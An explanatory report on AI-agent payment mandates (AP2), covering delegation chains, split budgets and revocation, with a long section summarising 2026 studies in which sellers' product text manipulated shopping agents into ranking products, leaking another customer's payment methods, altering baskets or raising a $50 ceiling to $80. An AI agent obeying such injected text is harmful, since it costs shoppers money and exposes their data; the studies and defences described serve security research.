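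Several processors had working support for the payment tokens, but with restrictions. Worldpay's version handles only guest card payments and doesn't offer 3-D Secure, the extra identity check that banks use for online card purchases. Demand for buying inside a chat was also uncertain. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large AI assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout in March 2026 and sent buyers to merchants' own checkouts instead.

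Many shops weren't ready for agents. The same benchmark tested 555 sites belonging to merchants that two payment processors name as clients. At 105 of them (18.9%), software that openly identified itself as automated couldn't read the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Among 330 merchants with online stores, the software could determine the full price of an order at only 18, partly because it couldn't gather enough evidence from many sites. When an agent can't determine the full price, a mandate's $300 ceiling still works if the merchant signs a checkout with the final total, but the agent can't tell beforehand which offers will fall within the limit.

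The card industry was still preparing in the autumn. EMVCo took comments on its shared intent service until 30 September, and nobody was yet required to adopt it. On 8 October, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) quoted Fourez's view that people would have to gain confidence through use before letting agents pay for them. Three weeks later, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that merchants and processors were preparing for agents to pay with tokens that stand in for customers' chosen cards.

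On 3 November, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported a broad partnership between Mastercard and OpenAI. The two companies could combine their designs by attaching a user's signed mandate to the request for a payment token. The processor could then compare the platform's allowance with the ceiling the user had approved, and the merchant would have her grip size.

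## Passing a mandate on to a second and third agent

The designs so far assume that the agent with the user's permission does the buying itself, but a trip may take several agents. Suppose a traveller wants a few days in Lisbon for up to $1,000, and her software travel agent delegates the bookings to a flight agent and a hotel agent. AP2's version 0.2 specification describes delegation from one shopping agent to another as conceptually possible but "outside the scope of the current specification". Each open mandate names one agent's key, and only the agent holding that key can sign purchases under it.

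### Asking for a signature, borrowing a key or receiving a new mandate

The flight agent can send the fare it finds to the travel agent, which gets a checkout from the airline and signs the closed mandates itself. This already works under AP2. The travel agent can compare the fare with the traveller's terms and track the total. But it has to be running whenever a cheap fare appears, and the signed record won't show that another company's agent chose the flight.

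The travel agent could instead lend the flight agent its private key. The flight agent could then also spend the hotel money, and use any other customer's mandate that names the same key. Merchants couldn't tell the two agents apart. The travel agent couldn't take the key back, only abandon it along with every mandate that depends on it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for how agents should hand out tasks, also warns against passing on the keys to online services. Doing so violates the principle of least privilege, under which each party gets only the access its task requires.

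The third option is a derived mandate, in which the travel agent signs a narrower mandate that names the flight agent's own key. Oliver (2026), in *Delegate SD-JWT*, specifies the format that AP2 uses to link mandates, and it allows any number of links. For the flight, the chain would work like this:

1. The traveller approves an open mandate that names the travel agent's key.
2. The travel agent writes a second open mandate with tighter limits and the flight agent's key. It signs this with its own key, and the signed data includes a digest of the traveller's mandate.
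3. The flight agent finds a fare, signs a closed mandate for it and presents the whole chain.
4. The verifier checks the first signature against a key it already trusts. It checks each later signature against the key named in the record before it, and confirms that the digests match.

Oliver warns that a verifier must check the digest at every link. Suppose the travel agent uses the same key for the traveller's $1,000 holiday and another customer's $5,000 business trip. If the verifier skips the digests, a dishonest flight agent could link its holiday mandate to the business customer's mandate and spend that customer's money.

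AP2's checking rules would already suit such a chain, because verifiers must evaluate every constraint in every open mandate. AP2 lacks rules for establishing whether the traveller allowed the travel agent to hire anyone, who adds up the spending, and how a cancellation reaches the flight agent.

### Delegation by credential

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way to prove an agent's authority several months before AP2 appeared. It extends OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another:

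1. The traveller logs in with an OpenID provider, such as Google, which issues a token that identifies her.
2. She registers the travel agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by their digests, and says what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent shows the tokens to an airline, which can verify them with the provider.

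Verifiable credentials could carry the same information, and the airline could check them without going through a central provider that could track where the traveller's agent goes. But developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID systems already have, such as revoking a permission before it expires.

For a second agent, South and colleagues suggest a read-back. In their example, a project management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and describes what it is allowed to see. Bob replies with a structured version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either Alice or the user approves it. The approver can then catch a misreading by Bob, but if the approver is Alice, Alice's own earlier mistakes will probably survive. South and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme may depend on the other party to enforce the limits.

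South's later paper for the OpenID Foundation sets a higher standard. It requires that the service at the end of the chain be able to verify the whole path back to the user, and that each step be able to narrow the permissions (attenuation).

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design from November, also lets the user decide whether an agent may delegate to other agents. The user signs a mandate with a passkey, the kind of key that replaces passwords on phones and laptops. The mandate states whether delegation is allowed, the agent's key, the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need the user's fresh approval, and an expiry time. If delegation is allowed, the child mandate for the next agent can't add services or actions, last longer than its parent, or accept weaker protection for the key.

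Each sub-agent gets its own key, which ideally never leaves secure hardware. Every signature also includes a counter that has to increase. If someone copied a key, the two copies would eventually produce counter values out of order, and the service would revoke the credential.

The yes-or-no field for delegation would be a useful addition to AP2, which has no such constraint. But Ganesan hasn't yet built the full system, and designed it mainly for agents that write and publish code. The rule for child mandates doesn't mention spending totals or the list of actions that need fresh approval. If the traveller wanted to approve every non-refundable booking herself, a child mandate might leave that requirement out, so services would need to check the parent mandate's list as well.

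### Macaroons, UCAN, token exchange and current drafts

Permissions that a holder can narrow predate AI agents. Macaroons, from 2014, let a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer, but every service that checks one needs the issuer's secret and could use it to forge others. UCAN uses public-key signatures instead and nests each token inside the next. Prakash (2026) criticises this nesting in *AIP* because the tokens grow with the square of the chain's length. With OAuth token exchange, an agent asks a central server for a narrower token to give to its sub-agent. This simplifies revocation, but the server has to be online. The server can also record earlier agents in a nested field, but according to the September version of *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), that field is only informational and can't enforce narrowing over two or more hops.

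That document is one of several 2026 drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) specifies which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets one program sign part of its permission over to another without asking the server each time. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) is the August version of the September draft, and Asor intends it to converge with Niyikiza's.

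These are proposals, not IETF standards, so a merchant can't yet choose one format and expect every agent to support it. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and the April version of Oliver's draft expired on 23 October 2026.

Longer chains need little extra data or computing. Prakash built AIP, an identity protocol for agents, on Biscuit, a newer format with public-key signatures. Each link added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond.

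### Why the permitted set can only shrink

Let C<sub>k</sub> be the set of constraints in the k-th mandate of a chain. The purchases that this mandate permits on its own are

P<sub>k</sub> = {x : x satisfies every constraint in C<sub>k</sub>}.

A purchase is valid only if it satisfies every constraint in the chain, so the set that a chain of n mandates permits is the intersection

F<sub>n</sub> = P<sub>1</sub> ∩ P<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ P<sub>n</sub>.

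Another mandate gives F<sub>n+1</sub> = F<sub>n</sub> ∩ P<sub>n+1</sub>, which can't contain anything that F<sub>n</sub> doesn't. For example, suppose the flight agent hires a third agent to search for discount fares:

| Mandate | Its own limits | What the chain permits so far |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller to travel agent | Any of 20 airlines and hotels, up to $1,000 | Any of the 20, up to $1,000 |
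| Travel agent to flight agent | Three of those airlines, up to $700 | The three airlines, up to $700 |
| Flight agent to fare agent | One of the three, up to $900 | That airline, up to $700 |

The flight agent wrote $900 in the last mandate, but the $700 limit from earlier in the chain still applies. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation security, describes the same operation with roles. An agent's scope is the overlap between the scope it received and the scope its role allows, and infrastructure outside the agent computes that overlap.

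A verifier that follows AP2's rule would refuse a $900 fare but could accept one at $650. A verifier that follows *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) would reject the whole chain because one link sets a wider limit than its parent. This catches the flight agent's mistake early, but software has to compare the two limits. That is easy for $900 and $700, but it is harder to tell whether "within a mile of the station" is narrower than "in the old town". Testing the actual hotel against both limits is simpler, and it works for any constraint that software can check.

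The verifier has to see every limit. Oliver's format lets a holder decide whether the next agent may hide fields in the earlier mandate, but the holder shouldn't be able to let that agent hide spending or merchant limits.

### Two valid mandates that overspend

Suppose the travel agent doesn't know which booking will cost more, so it gives the flight agent and the hotel agent each a mandate to spend up to $700. Both child mandates are valid, since $700 is less than the $1,000 limit. The flight agent spends $690 and the hotel agent $680. Each purchase is within every limit in its own chain, but the traveller has paid $1,370, and the two mandates together permit up to $1,400.

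The formula doesn't prevent this because it tests one purchase at a time. If B is the traveller's budget and b<sub>i</sub> is the ceiling for sub-agent i, attenuation requires only that

b<sub>i</sub> ≤ B for each sub-agent.

To keep her within budget when each sub-agent can spend its full ceiling, the travel agent has to ensure that

Σ b<sub>i</sub> ≤ B.

AP2's budget constraint would catch the overspending if one verifier saw both payments and counted them against the traveller's original mandate. But the flight agent and the hotel agent may use different wallet providers, each of which sees only one payment of less than $1,000. AP2's receipts don't solve this, because an agent uses the receipt from a successful purchase to reduce what it may still buy, and the flight agent's receipt doesn't reduce the hotel agent's $700 limit.

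In Prakash's AIP, a budget is likewise a ceiling for one token. Verifiers don't add up the spending, so the software that runs the agents has to. AIP rejected all 100 test attempts to widen a child's permissions, but that check wouldn't catch the two $700 mandates, because neither one widens permissions.

The travel agent could split its budget by giving the flight agent $600 and the hotel agent $400, and deducting both amounts from its own allowance. *Concordat* (2026), a system for agents that hand work to each other, does this. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent with $1,000 could "give" a child agent minus $500 and end up with $1,500. The next version fixed the error. *L3M* (2026), another system for running agents, treats the child's share as a loan. A parent cannot lend more than it has left, and the loan returns to the parent when the child finishes.

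Splitting the budget between agents can block a trip that the traveller could afford. If the best flight costs $640 and the best hotel $310, the total is $950, but the flight agent has only $600. The travel agent would have to move $40 from the hotel agent's budget to the flight agent's, after checking that the hotel agent hadn't already spent it.

Returning unused money is also risky. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes what can happen when a reply gets lost. In the trip example, the flight agent might send a $600 payment and get no reply. The travel agent assumes the payment failed and gives the $600 to the hotel agent, which books a $950 suite. Then the airline confirms the flight payment, and the traveller has spent $1,550.

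Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the $600 reserved until the payment system gives a reliable answer, however long that takes. Their accounts must always satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Until the airline responds, $400 of the $1,000 issued is available and $600 is quarantined. If it never responds, the system can write off the $600 but can't release it for another purchase. The design stayed within budget in simulated crashes, retries and lost connections. However, it requires every payment to pass through a trusted gateway, and a traveller whose money is quarantined may miss a good fare.

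**Sharing a ledger.** Both agents could instead draw on the same $1,000, with a shared record that deducts each payment before the wallet provider releases the money. EMVCo's proposed register of users' instructions could act as that record for card payments. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, combines a ledger with a split. It reserves each sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and also deducts every purchase from the parent's budget.

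A pure ledger doesn't leave money unused in one agent's share when another needs it, but verifiers have to be able to reach the ledger. If the hotel's wallet provider loses the connection, it must either refuse the booking or risk overspending. Zhu and Wang prove that shared money can't stay available to several disconnected agents without this risk. Agents that need to work offline therefore need their own shares in advance. A ledger also favours whichever agent spends first. If the hotel agent spends $700, the remaining $300 won't pay for the flight.

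All payments could pass through one final checker that knows the traveller's original limits and the running total. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) describes such a checker as a program on a blockchain, a shared public record. The program controls the money, checks each payment against the user's signed mandate or standing rules, and can track how much the agent has spent that day. Acharya assessed the design's security by argument and did not measure it in use. An ordinary wallet provider could do the same job, but it would see every payment, and its failure would stop the whole trip.

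| Remedy | Result with a $640 flight and a $310 hotel | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split of $600 and $400 | The flight fails until the travel agent moves $40 | Money can be in the wrong place or stuck after a lost reply |
| Shared ledger | Both pass | Every verifier must be able to reach the ledger |
| One final verifier | Both pass | One company sees all the payments and can halt them all |

None of these remedies ensures that the traveller gets both bookings, and a non-refundable hotel is little use without a flight. For a trip with two sub-agents, the travel agent should probably keep its key, collect both offers and sign for them through one wallet provider. It can then check that the combined price is within the budget before it buys anything. Split budgets make more sense for dozens of sub-agents, or for offers that expire within seconds.

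### Cancelling a chain

Suppose the traveller cancels the trip at noon and tells the travel agent, but the flight agent holds a mandate that it can use until six without asking. At three it buys a non-refundable ticket, and every signature passes verification.

Every chain starts with the traveller's mandate, so if she cancels it, verifiers could treat all the mandates below it as cancelled too. A bank can tell verifiers about cancelled credentials by publishing a list, but Oliver points out that an individual holder can't easily distribute this information. This is easier if one company runs both agents. Ganesan's design receives alerts from the company that manages the user's logins and destroys the affected keys when that company revokes access. The September draft of *Agent Delegation Chain* reuses an existing format for listing the status of credentials. An airline that consults such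 a list loses some of the convenience of checking a chain offline, and an old copy could miss a recent cancellation.

Prakash relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour, so if the flight agent has to watch for a lower fare all week, the travel agent must stay online to issue new mandates.

South also suggests limiting the number of times an agent can act. A limit of one booking would cap the damage even if news of the cancellation came late, but the verifiers would have to keep a shared count. Otherwise, two of them could each allow one booking and the traveller could end up with two tickets.

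### Narrower but wrong

The travel agent can narrow a mandate in a way that spoils the trip. Suppose the traveller is going to a wedding at noon on 13 June, and an extension to AP2 lets her mandate specify arrival dates. She allows 11 to 13 June, because an early flight on the 13th would still get her there in time. The travel agent mistakes the date of the wedding for her preferred arrival date and gives the flight agent a mandate for the 13th only. The flight agent buys a ticket for a flight that lands at three in the afternoon, three hours after the wedding starts.

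This is valid attenuation, since the 13th is within the traveller's range. The formula guarantees that F<sub>2</sub> contains nothing outside F<sub>1</sub>, but not that it still contains the flight she needs. F<sub>2</sub> could be empty, and the flight agent would then search without being able to buy anything.

The access policies in Vatsa and colleagues' experiments also had a floor, a set of requests that a policy must allow. A single floor for the whole trip wouldn't work here, because the flight agent shouldn't be able to book hotels. The traveller would need a separate floor for each task, such as "the flight mandate must allow arrivals on the 12th". She could write these only if she knew in advance how the travel agent would divide the work.

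AIP requires each delegation to include a sentence that explains its purpose, and verifiers reject a token if the sentence is missing. The sentence could help someone investigate a mistake later. But software checks only that it isn't empty, so "Get the traveller to Lisbon on 13 June" would pass.

Attenuating a mandate also doesn't pass on context. Suppose the traveller uses a wheelchair and said so in her request. AP2 has no field for this, and the travel agent's mandates contain only merchants, products and amounts. The hotel agent books a room up a flight of stairs, and the flight agent chooses a connection with 35 minutes to change planes. Both agents stayed within their authority, but neither had been told about the wheelchair.

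One extra field wouldn't fully solve this, because the same fact leads to different requirements at each step. The hotel agent has to look for step-free access and a suitable bathroom. The flight agent has to arrange assistance at the airport and tell the airline about the chair's battery. The travel agent could turn some of these requirements into constraints, but it may lack information about what each booking requires, which is partly why it uses specialist agents.

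### Sending the original request along

The traveller could sign her own words as well as the mandate, and each agent could pass her words on unchanged. The hotel agent would learn about the wheelchair even if the travel agent didn't mention it. The flight agent could see that the wedding starts at noon and ask before buying a ticket that lands at three. The signature would also let the flight agent distinguish her words from the travel agent's additions. In Liu's game experiments, access to the full record recovered most of what repeated summaries had lost, so sub-agents would probably benefit from the original request too.

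The request helps only if the sub-agent compares it with the mandate and stops when the two conflict. A sub-agent that follows the most recent instruction would still buy the three o'clock flight.

Passing on the full request reduces the traveller's privacy, because it reveals her disability, the reason for her trip and her $1,000 budget. If the travel agent sends all of it to sub-agents at ten companies, all ten learn about her health, including some that only compare prices. She has no technical way to make them delete it. South notes a related conflict between accountability and privacy, since the records that make agents traceable can also become a detailed profile of the user.

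Selective disclosure could reduce this cost. The traveller's device could sign the request in separate pieces, and the travel agent could send each sub-agent only the pieces it needs:

| Piece of the request | Flight agent | Hotel agent | Price-comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a wheelchair | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wedding at noon on 13 June | Yes | No | No |
| Travel dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
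| $1,000 for the whole trip | No | No | No |

*PAP* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, makes such choices part of the mandate. Each mandate specifies what an agent may do and what context it may disclose, and the first agent withholds information by default. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can keep a spending limit private. They are less useful for the wheelchair, because the hotel has to know about it to prepare the room.

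Withholding by default brings back the original problem, since the travel agent again selects what the other agents receive. It could treat dates and a price as all a hotel agent needs and leave out the wheelchair. The traveller could prevent this by marking the wheelchair statement as required for every booking when she approves the mandate. In Oliver's format, the travel agent can also keep the hotel agent from dropping the statement by signing the fields it reveals, because removing one would then break the chain. The hotel would then receive the signed statement with the booking, though its software would still need to show it to whoever assigns the rooms.

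## Experiments in which merchant text changed what the agent bought

A shopping agent reads product descriptions as well as the user's request. Sellers write these descriptions, and no mandate covers them. In 2026, three research teams attacked test versions of AP2. Each showed that a seller's text could change what an agent recommended or how much it could spend, while every signature stayed valid.

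### Ten searches for basketball shoes

The first study, *Whispers of Wealth*, appeared in January and examined version 0.1. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta built a shopping system from four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave it the same request for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial. They ran ten trials with ordinary listings and ten in which one product's description contained an instruction to rank that product first.

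The agent followed the instruction in all ten of those trials. In six, the ranking clearly went against the user's preferences, such as brand. In the other four, the promoted shoes partly matched the request, so the effect is harder to judge. In a separate attack, a dishonest user got the system to reveal another customer's stored details in two of ten trials.

Ten trials are too few to establish a rate, and the usual 95% interval runs from 72% to 100% for the ranking attack and from 6% to 51% for the data leak. The team measured which shoes came first in the list, not which ones anyone bought, and the user would still have had to approve the cart. The study is best read as an early demonstration that the attack was possible.

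### A $50 camera for $80

Aviv and colleagues analysed version 0.2 much more broadly in August. They split a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to storing records, and described five ways of deploying AP2, such as behind a marketplace. They listed 48 threats and scored each from 0 to 10 in every deployment where it applied. Eight threats reached 7.0, the threshold for "High", in at least one deployment.

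The score is

0.97 × (protocol severity + agent factors) / 2,

where the agent factors cover matters such as autonomy and unpredictability, and the 0.97 reflects that the attacks exist only as demonstrations. Poisoned context, meaning hostile text that reaches the agent before anyone signs, has a severity of 8.3 and agent factors of 6.5, so it scores 7.2. One person assigned the original scores. Eight other raters, working on a sample of 25 threats, arrived at the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The scores rank the threats but don't say how often an attack would work.

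The team built five demonstrations that together cover the eight high-rated threats. One of them depends on merchant text. In it, a user wants one camera for no more than $50, and a consent sub-agent within her shopping agent compares each draft mandate with her request.

1. An update loosens the consent sub-agent's instructions, so it now accepts departures from the request that the transaction seems to justify.
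2. The merchant's listing claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
3. The merchant's quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies the range into `payment.amount_range` and leaves out the list of permitted payees.
4. The trusted surface shows the $80 ceiling and the missing payee limit as headroom for checkout. The user has seen no warning, so she approves.
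5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

The wallet provider has no reason to refuse, because $80 is within the limit she signed. The demonstration assumes that she would approve at step 4, without testing this on real people. The assumption is plausible, because Yan's participants often approved actions they hadn't requested.

The other four demonstrations exploit the software around the mandates. In one, a competitor's tool has nearly the same name as a legitimate one and collects live transaction details. In the other three, a wallet provider mixes up the records of two merchants, an attacker steers the agent back to version 0.1, and a fraudster with a stolen card writes a reassuring risk score into data that travels with the payment.

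In all five cases, AP2 protects the finished mandate but leaves some of the listings, tool results and messages that shaped the transaction unsigned. Aviv and colleagues recommend binding the relevant context to the mandate, or refusing transactions without that binding. A signature on the listing would prove what the merchant claimed about headroom, but not that the claim was true. Their more specific remedy looks stronger. It lets merchant text report a price but never raise a limit, and the trusted surface rejects any ceiling above the user's own. For that to work, someone has to record her $50 as a number before the agent reads the merchant's text, which she could do by typing it into a box on the screen.

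### Three attacks on the unmodified reference system

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, from September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman measured how often a merchant's text changes what the agent buys. They ran AP2's version 0.2.0 reference code without changing its source files, filled the wallet with 51 fictional users, and acted as a malicious merchant who could write anything in a product description.

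| Attack | What the seller's text does | What counted as success | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | The wallet sent that customer's card label to the agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to alter the basket | The signed basket had, for example, an unrequested item, a raised price or the attacker as payee | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
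| Selection Whisper | Makes a false claim about stock or about which product replaces another | The agent recommended the more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

The first two attacks use instructions to the agent, while the third uses only a false claim. In the office chair example, a merchant might say that the maker has discontinued the $260 chair and replaced it with a $299 model. An agent that believes this and picks the $299 chair has reasoned sensibly from what it read.

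Ordinary code scored the first two by checking the system's log and the signed basket, so a model that mentioned the other customer's email address while refusing to look her up didn't count as a success. The third was harder to score because a reply can name the promoted product in order to reject it. The team wrote a program to identify which product each reply recommended, and compared its results with independent annotations of 2,391 replies. The two disagreed on 52, and in 51 of those the program missed a success that the annotations had counted, so any scoring error probably makes the published rates too low.

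The rates are also higher because the attackers rewrote their text over three rounds and reported the results of the last. Changes in wording alone raised Vault Whisper's rate from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% and then 56%. A dishonest seller could refine a listing the same way, because the sample agents and their models are public, but an average listing would do much worse.

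The 73.3% also comes from a different model, the successor to the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used for the first two attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted the false claim only 23.3% of the time.

*Standing, Not Truth* (October 2026) reran the 90 scenarios with and without the false claim. In 15 of them, the agent chose the promoted product even without the claim. In the other 75, the claim changed the decision 39 times, or 52%. The original 73.3% may therefore include some choices that the claim didn't cause.

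No people took part in these experiments. Louck, Dvir and Stulman attacked the reference agent designed for a user who is present and would see the finished basket before paying. Their rates therefore include agent errors that some shoppers would have caught. A shopper could notice an unrequested item or a strange total, but the $299 chair would be harder to catch because it is a real product at its real price.

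### Which models believed the claim

Louck and colleagues repeated Selection Whisper on seventeen Google models and on one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Google models ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Company | Recommended the promoted product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 61.9% |
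| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.2% |

Using a stronger model didn't reliably help, as the results for the two Pro models show. The team found that a length limit was cutting off Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies before they named a product, which had made the model seem immune at first, with a rate of zero.

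Claude Opus 5 resisted by treating the claim as something to check. It declined to recommend an unfamiliar premium brand, asked the merchant about availability, or suggested a third product. So a model can learn to question such claims, although asking the same merchant helps only if the answer comes from a more reliable source than the listing. The study doesn't cover the newer models that all three companies have since released.

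A good result for one Anthropic model doesn't carry over to all of them. In a related set of 32 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on the false claim nine times, while Claude Opus 5 never did and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so once. Sonnet had obeyed a direct instruction to promote a product in only 7 of 90 scenarios. The two sets of scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the team's explanation that developers train models to ignore orders in web pages, and a sentence about stock doesn't contain an order.

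An agent can't ignore such sentences either, because makers do discontinue chairs and a useful agent should react when a shop says so. *Standing, Not Truth* points out that the listings had no field showing whether a product was still available, so the agent had nothing to check the claim against. In that paper's own shopping task, the user chose by star rating, which the agent could read for itself, and the attack didn't work there.

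The weakness also appears outside AP2. Louck and colleagues tested a similar claim on two unrelated systems for running agents, uAgents and CoralOS. Without the claim, the agent never chose the more expensive product on either system, but with it the agent chose that product in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents and 29 of 30 on CoralOS.

The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant, which rejected the claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing such a claim, it followed the claim in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. A page without any claim never had that effect. The assistant's defences apparently covered text the user typed but not the pages it fetched, which is how a seller's text would reach it. The premium version once identified the page as a prompt injection test and refused, but followed the same page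 in 11 of the other 12 trials. The samples are small and the assistant only gave recommendations, but the difference between pasted and fetched text is too large to attribute to chance.

### What the constraints stopped

The reference agent in the main experiment left its constraints empty. That suits a purchase with the user present, but it means the 90%, 56% and 73.3% figures don't measure how well constraints work. AP2's other sample agent, which buys when the user is absent, fills in a payee list and a price limit.

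Louck and colleagues ran AP2's own checking code on bad outcomes from tests of 27 models to see which ones those two constraints would have caught. In these tests, the merchant's text stated false facts about the transaction, for example that the payment should go to a different company.

| Bad outcome | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
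| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price stopped all of them |
| Extra item added, with the total unchanged | 597 | The ceiling accepted all of them |
| More expensive product promoted | 567 | A tight ceiling stopped all of them, but a generous one let them through |

The payee list gives the clearest result because it depends only on the attacker's absence from the list. The price result depends on where the user sets her limit. A limit of $349 stops a charge of $401.35, and a limit of $400 stops it by only $1.35. A limit of $450 would let all 534 inflated prices through. A user who leaves before her agent has found a product can't know the exact price, so she will probably allow some slack, which a merchant can use to charge her more.

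The test that produced the 597 extra items left out AP2's line-item rule, which is meant to prevent this problem. The rule should reject any extra item that has its own line in the basket. The merchant runs that check, so a malicious merchant could skip it, though the signed records would still show the extra line afterwards. A merchant could also avoid the rule by bundling the accessory into the main product under a single code. In these tests the user paid nothing extra for the added items, so this gap did less financial harm than a redirected payment would.

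The line-item rule might also have blocked some of the 567 promoted products. An agent that believes the false claim still can't buy the promoted product if the mandate lists only the cheaper one, but it can if the mandate lists both and the price is within the limit.

None of the constraints affects Vault Whisper. The agent asks the wallet for payment methods before there is a basket, so there is no mandate to check yet.

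### The added checks and where they end

Louck and colleagues propose three further checks, which they call A-VIP. Each deals with one of the attacks.

A-VIP counters Vault Whisper by taking the choice of customer away from the agent. In the reference system, the agent gives the wallet an email address and gets back that person's payment methods. Under A-VIP, the agent gives only its session number, the wallet works out who is logged in, and the agent receives a single-use token tied to one basket and one merchant. A seller's text can no longer direct the agent to another customer's payment methods, because the agent's request no longer includes an email address. The team confirmed the design with a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a small simulated system.

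The team acknowledges that a simpler fix would also stop the leak: the wallet could refuse lookups for any account other than the one logged in, as most websites already do. The 90% figure therefore reflects a missing access check in the sample code as much as the models' susceptibility to manipulation. Google accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the attack still worked on the latest reference system when the team wrote the paper.

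For Branded Whisper, A-VIP compares the signed basket with what the merchant displayed. The shopping agent's software keeps a snapshot of each listing, and a basket passes only if

- every item and unit price matches the snapshot,
- no quantity is higher than the user requested,
- the currency is one that the merchant displayed, and
- the total equals the sum of the lines.

A-VIP also requires the payee to be the merchant that showed the product, and it rejects reused mandates, as the eBay team's replay checks do. Together these rules caught all seven kinds of altered basket in the tests. They use only arithmetic and comparisons, so rewording the attack doesn't help. The snapshot has to be accurate, however. The A-VIP team assumes an honest shopping agent, which AP2 does not, so a company adopting A-VIP would need ordinary code, outside the language model's control, to record the listings.

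Selection Whisper gets past all of these checks. The team ran them on 68 baskets in which a false claim had steered the agent's choice, and the checks rejected none. Each basket held a product that the merchant had displayed, at the displayed price, with a correct total.

The third check therefore concerns spending. If the user has stated no budget and the agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets her request, the software asks her to confirm. This flagged all 68 baskets. Of 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, it also interrupted the 16 that stated no budget, but not the 8 that did.

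Stating a budget switches the confirmation off. This removes the interruptions, as the team concludes, but the rule as they describe it doesn't support their claim that the protection remains. The woman who wants a chair has a budget of $300, so if a false claim moves her agent from the $260 chair to the $299 one, A-VIP treats the extra $39 as already approved. The 68 flagged baskets show only what happens without a budget. With one, the rule protects her only against products that cost more than her limit, and AP2's ceiling already does that.

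When the question appears, it helps only if she reads it. A merchant can also avoid the question by pricing the promoted product at or below the cheapest alternative, for instance to get rid of a poor chair nobody wants. Software also has to know which products "meet her request" before it can find the cheapest. This is easy for a particular shoe in size 10 but hard for a chair that suits a bad back.

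A-VIP also includes a text scanner, which the team treats as secondary, with good reason. The scanner wrongly blocked 12% of harmless texts in a stress test of 50, and attackers who could see its verdicts got 79% of their rewritten Branded instructions past it.

### Does AP2 sign the decision?

Louck and colleagues argue that AP2's signatures cover the transaction but not the decision behind it. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* acknowledges that injected text may make the agent choose a malicious product, and says the protocol relies on constraints to limit the harm.

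On money, the test results mostly support AP2. With a payee list and a tight ceiling in place, nobody could send the payment elsewhere or charge more than the limit. Suppose the ceiling is C and the cheapest suitable product costs p. The most that a false claim can add to the bill is then

C − p,

which for the chair is $300 − $260, or $40. That is a real bound, and few shoppers would be ruined by it.

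The bound applies to only one purchase at a time, and a seller can repeat a false claim to every shopper. If such a claim about the $260 chair moved half of 10,000 shoppers to the $299 chair, they would pay $195,000 more, and no mandate would fail. The bound also covers only dollar losses, not others such as bad concert seats.

The critics' slogan goes too far for narrow mandates. If a user picks the gold sneakers herself and signs a mandate for that one product, the mandate records her own decision, and a later claim that the shoes have sold out can at worst leave her without them. The slogan is much more accurate when the agent chooses the product. An agent looking for a chair has to search the shops and read sellers' descriptions before it can draft the mandate, so a false claim can determine which chairs the mandate lists. The woman would then approve a mandate for the $299 chair, and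 its constraint would prevent her agent from buying the $260 one.

In the camera demonstration, merchant text also influenced the ceiling. AP2's bound depends on the numbers and lists in the mandate, and it assumes that the merchant did not influence them. The critics haven't shown how often this happens when the user is absent, because Louck and colleagues left for later work a live test of false claims against the agent that fills in the mandate's constraints.

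The trusted surface could make such a choice easier to catch by showing what the agent passed over and why, such as "Skipped a $260 chair because the seller says it is discontinued." The woman could then look for the chair at another shop before she signs.

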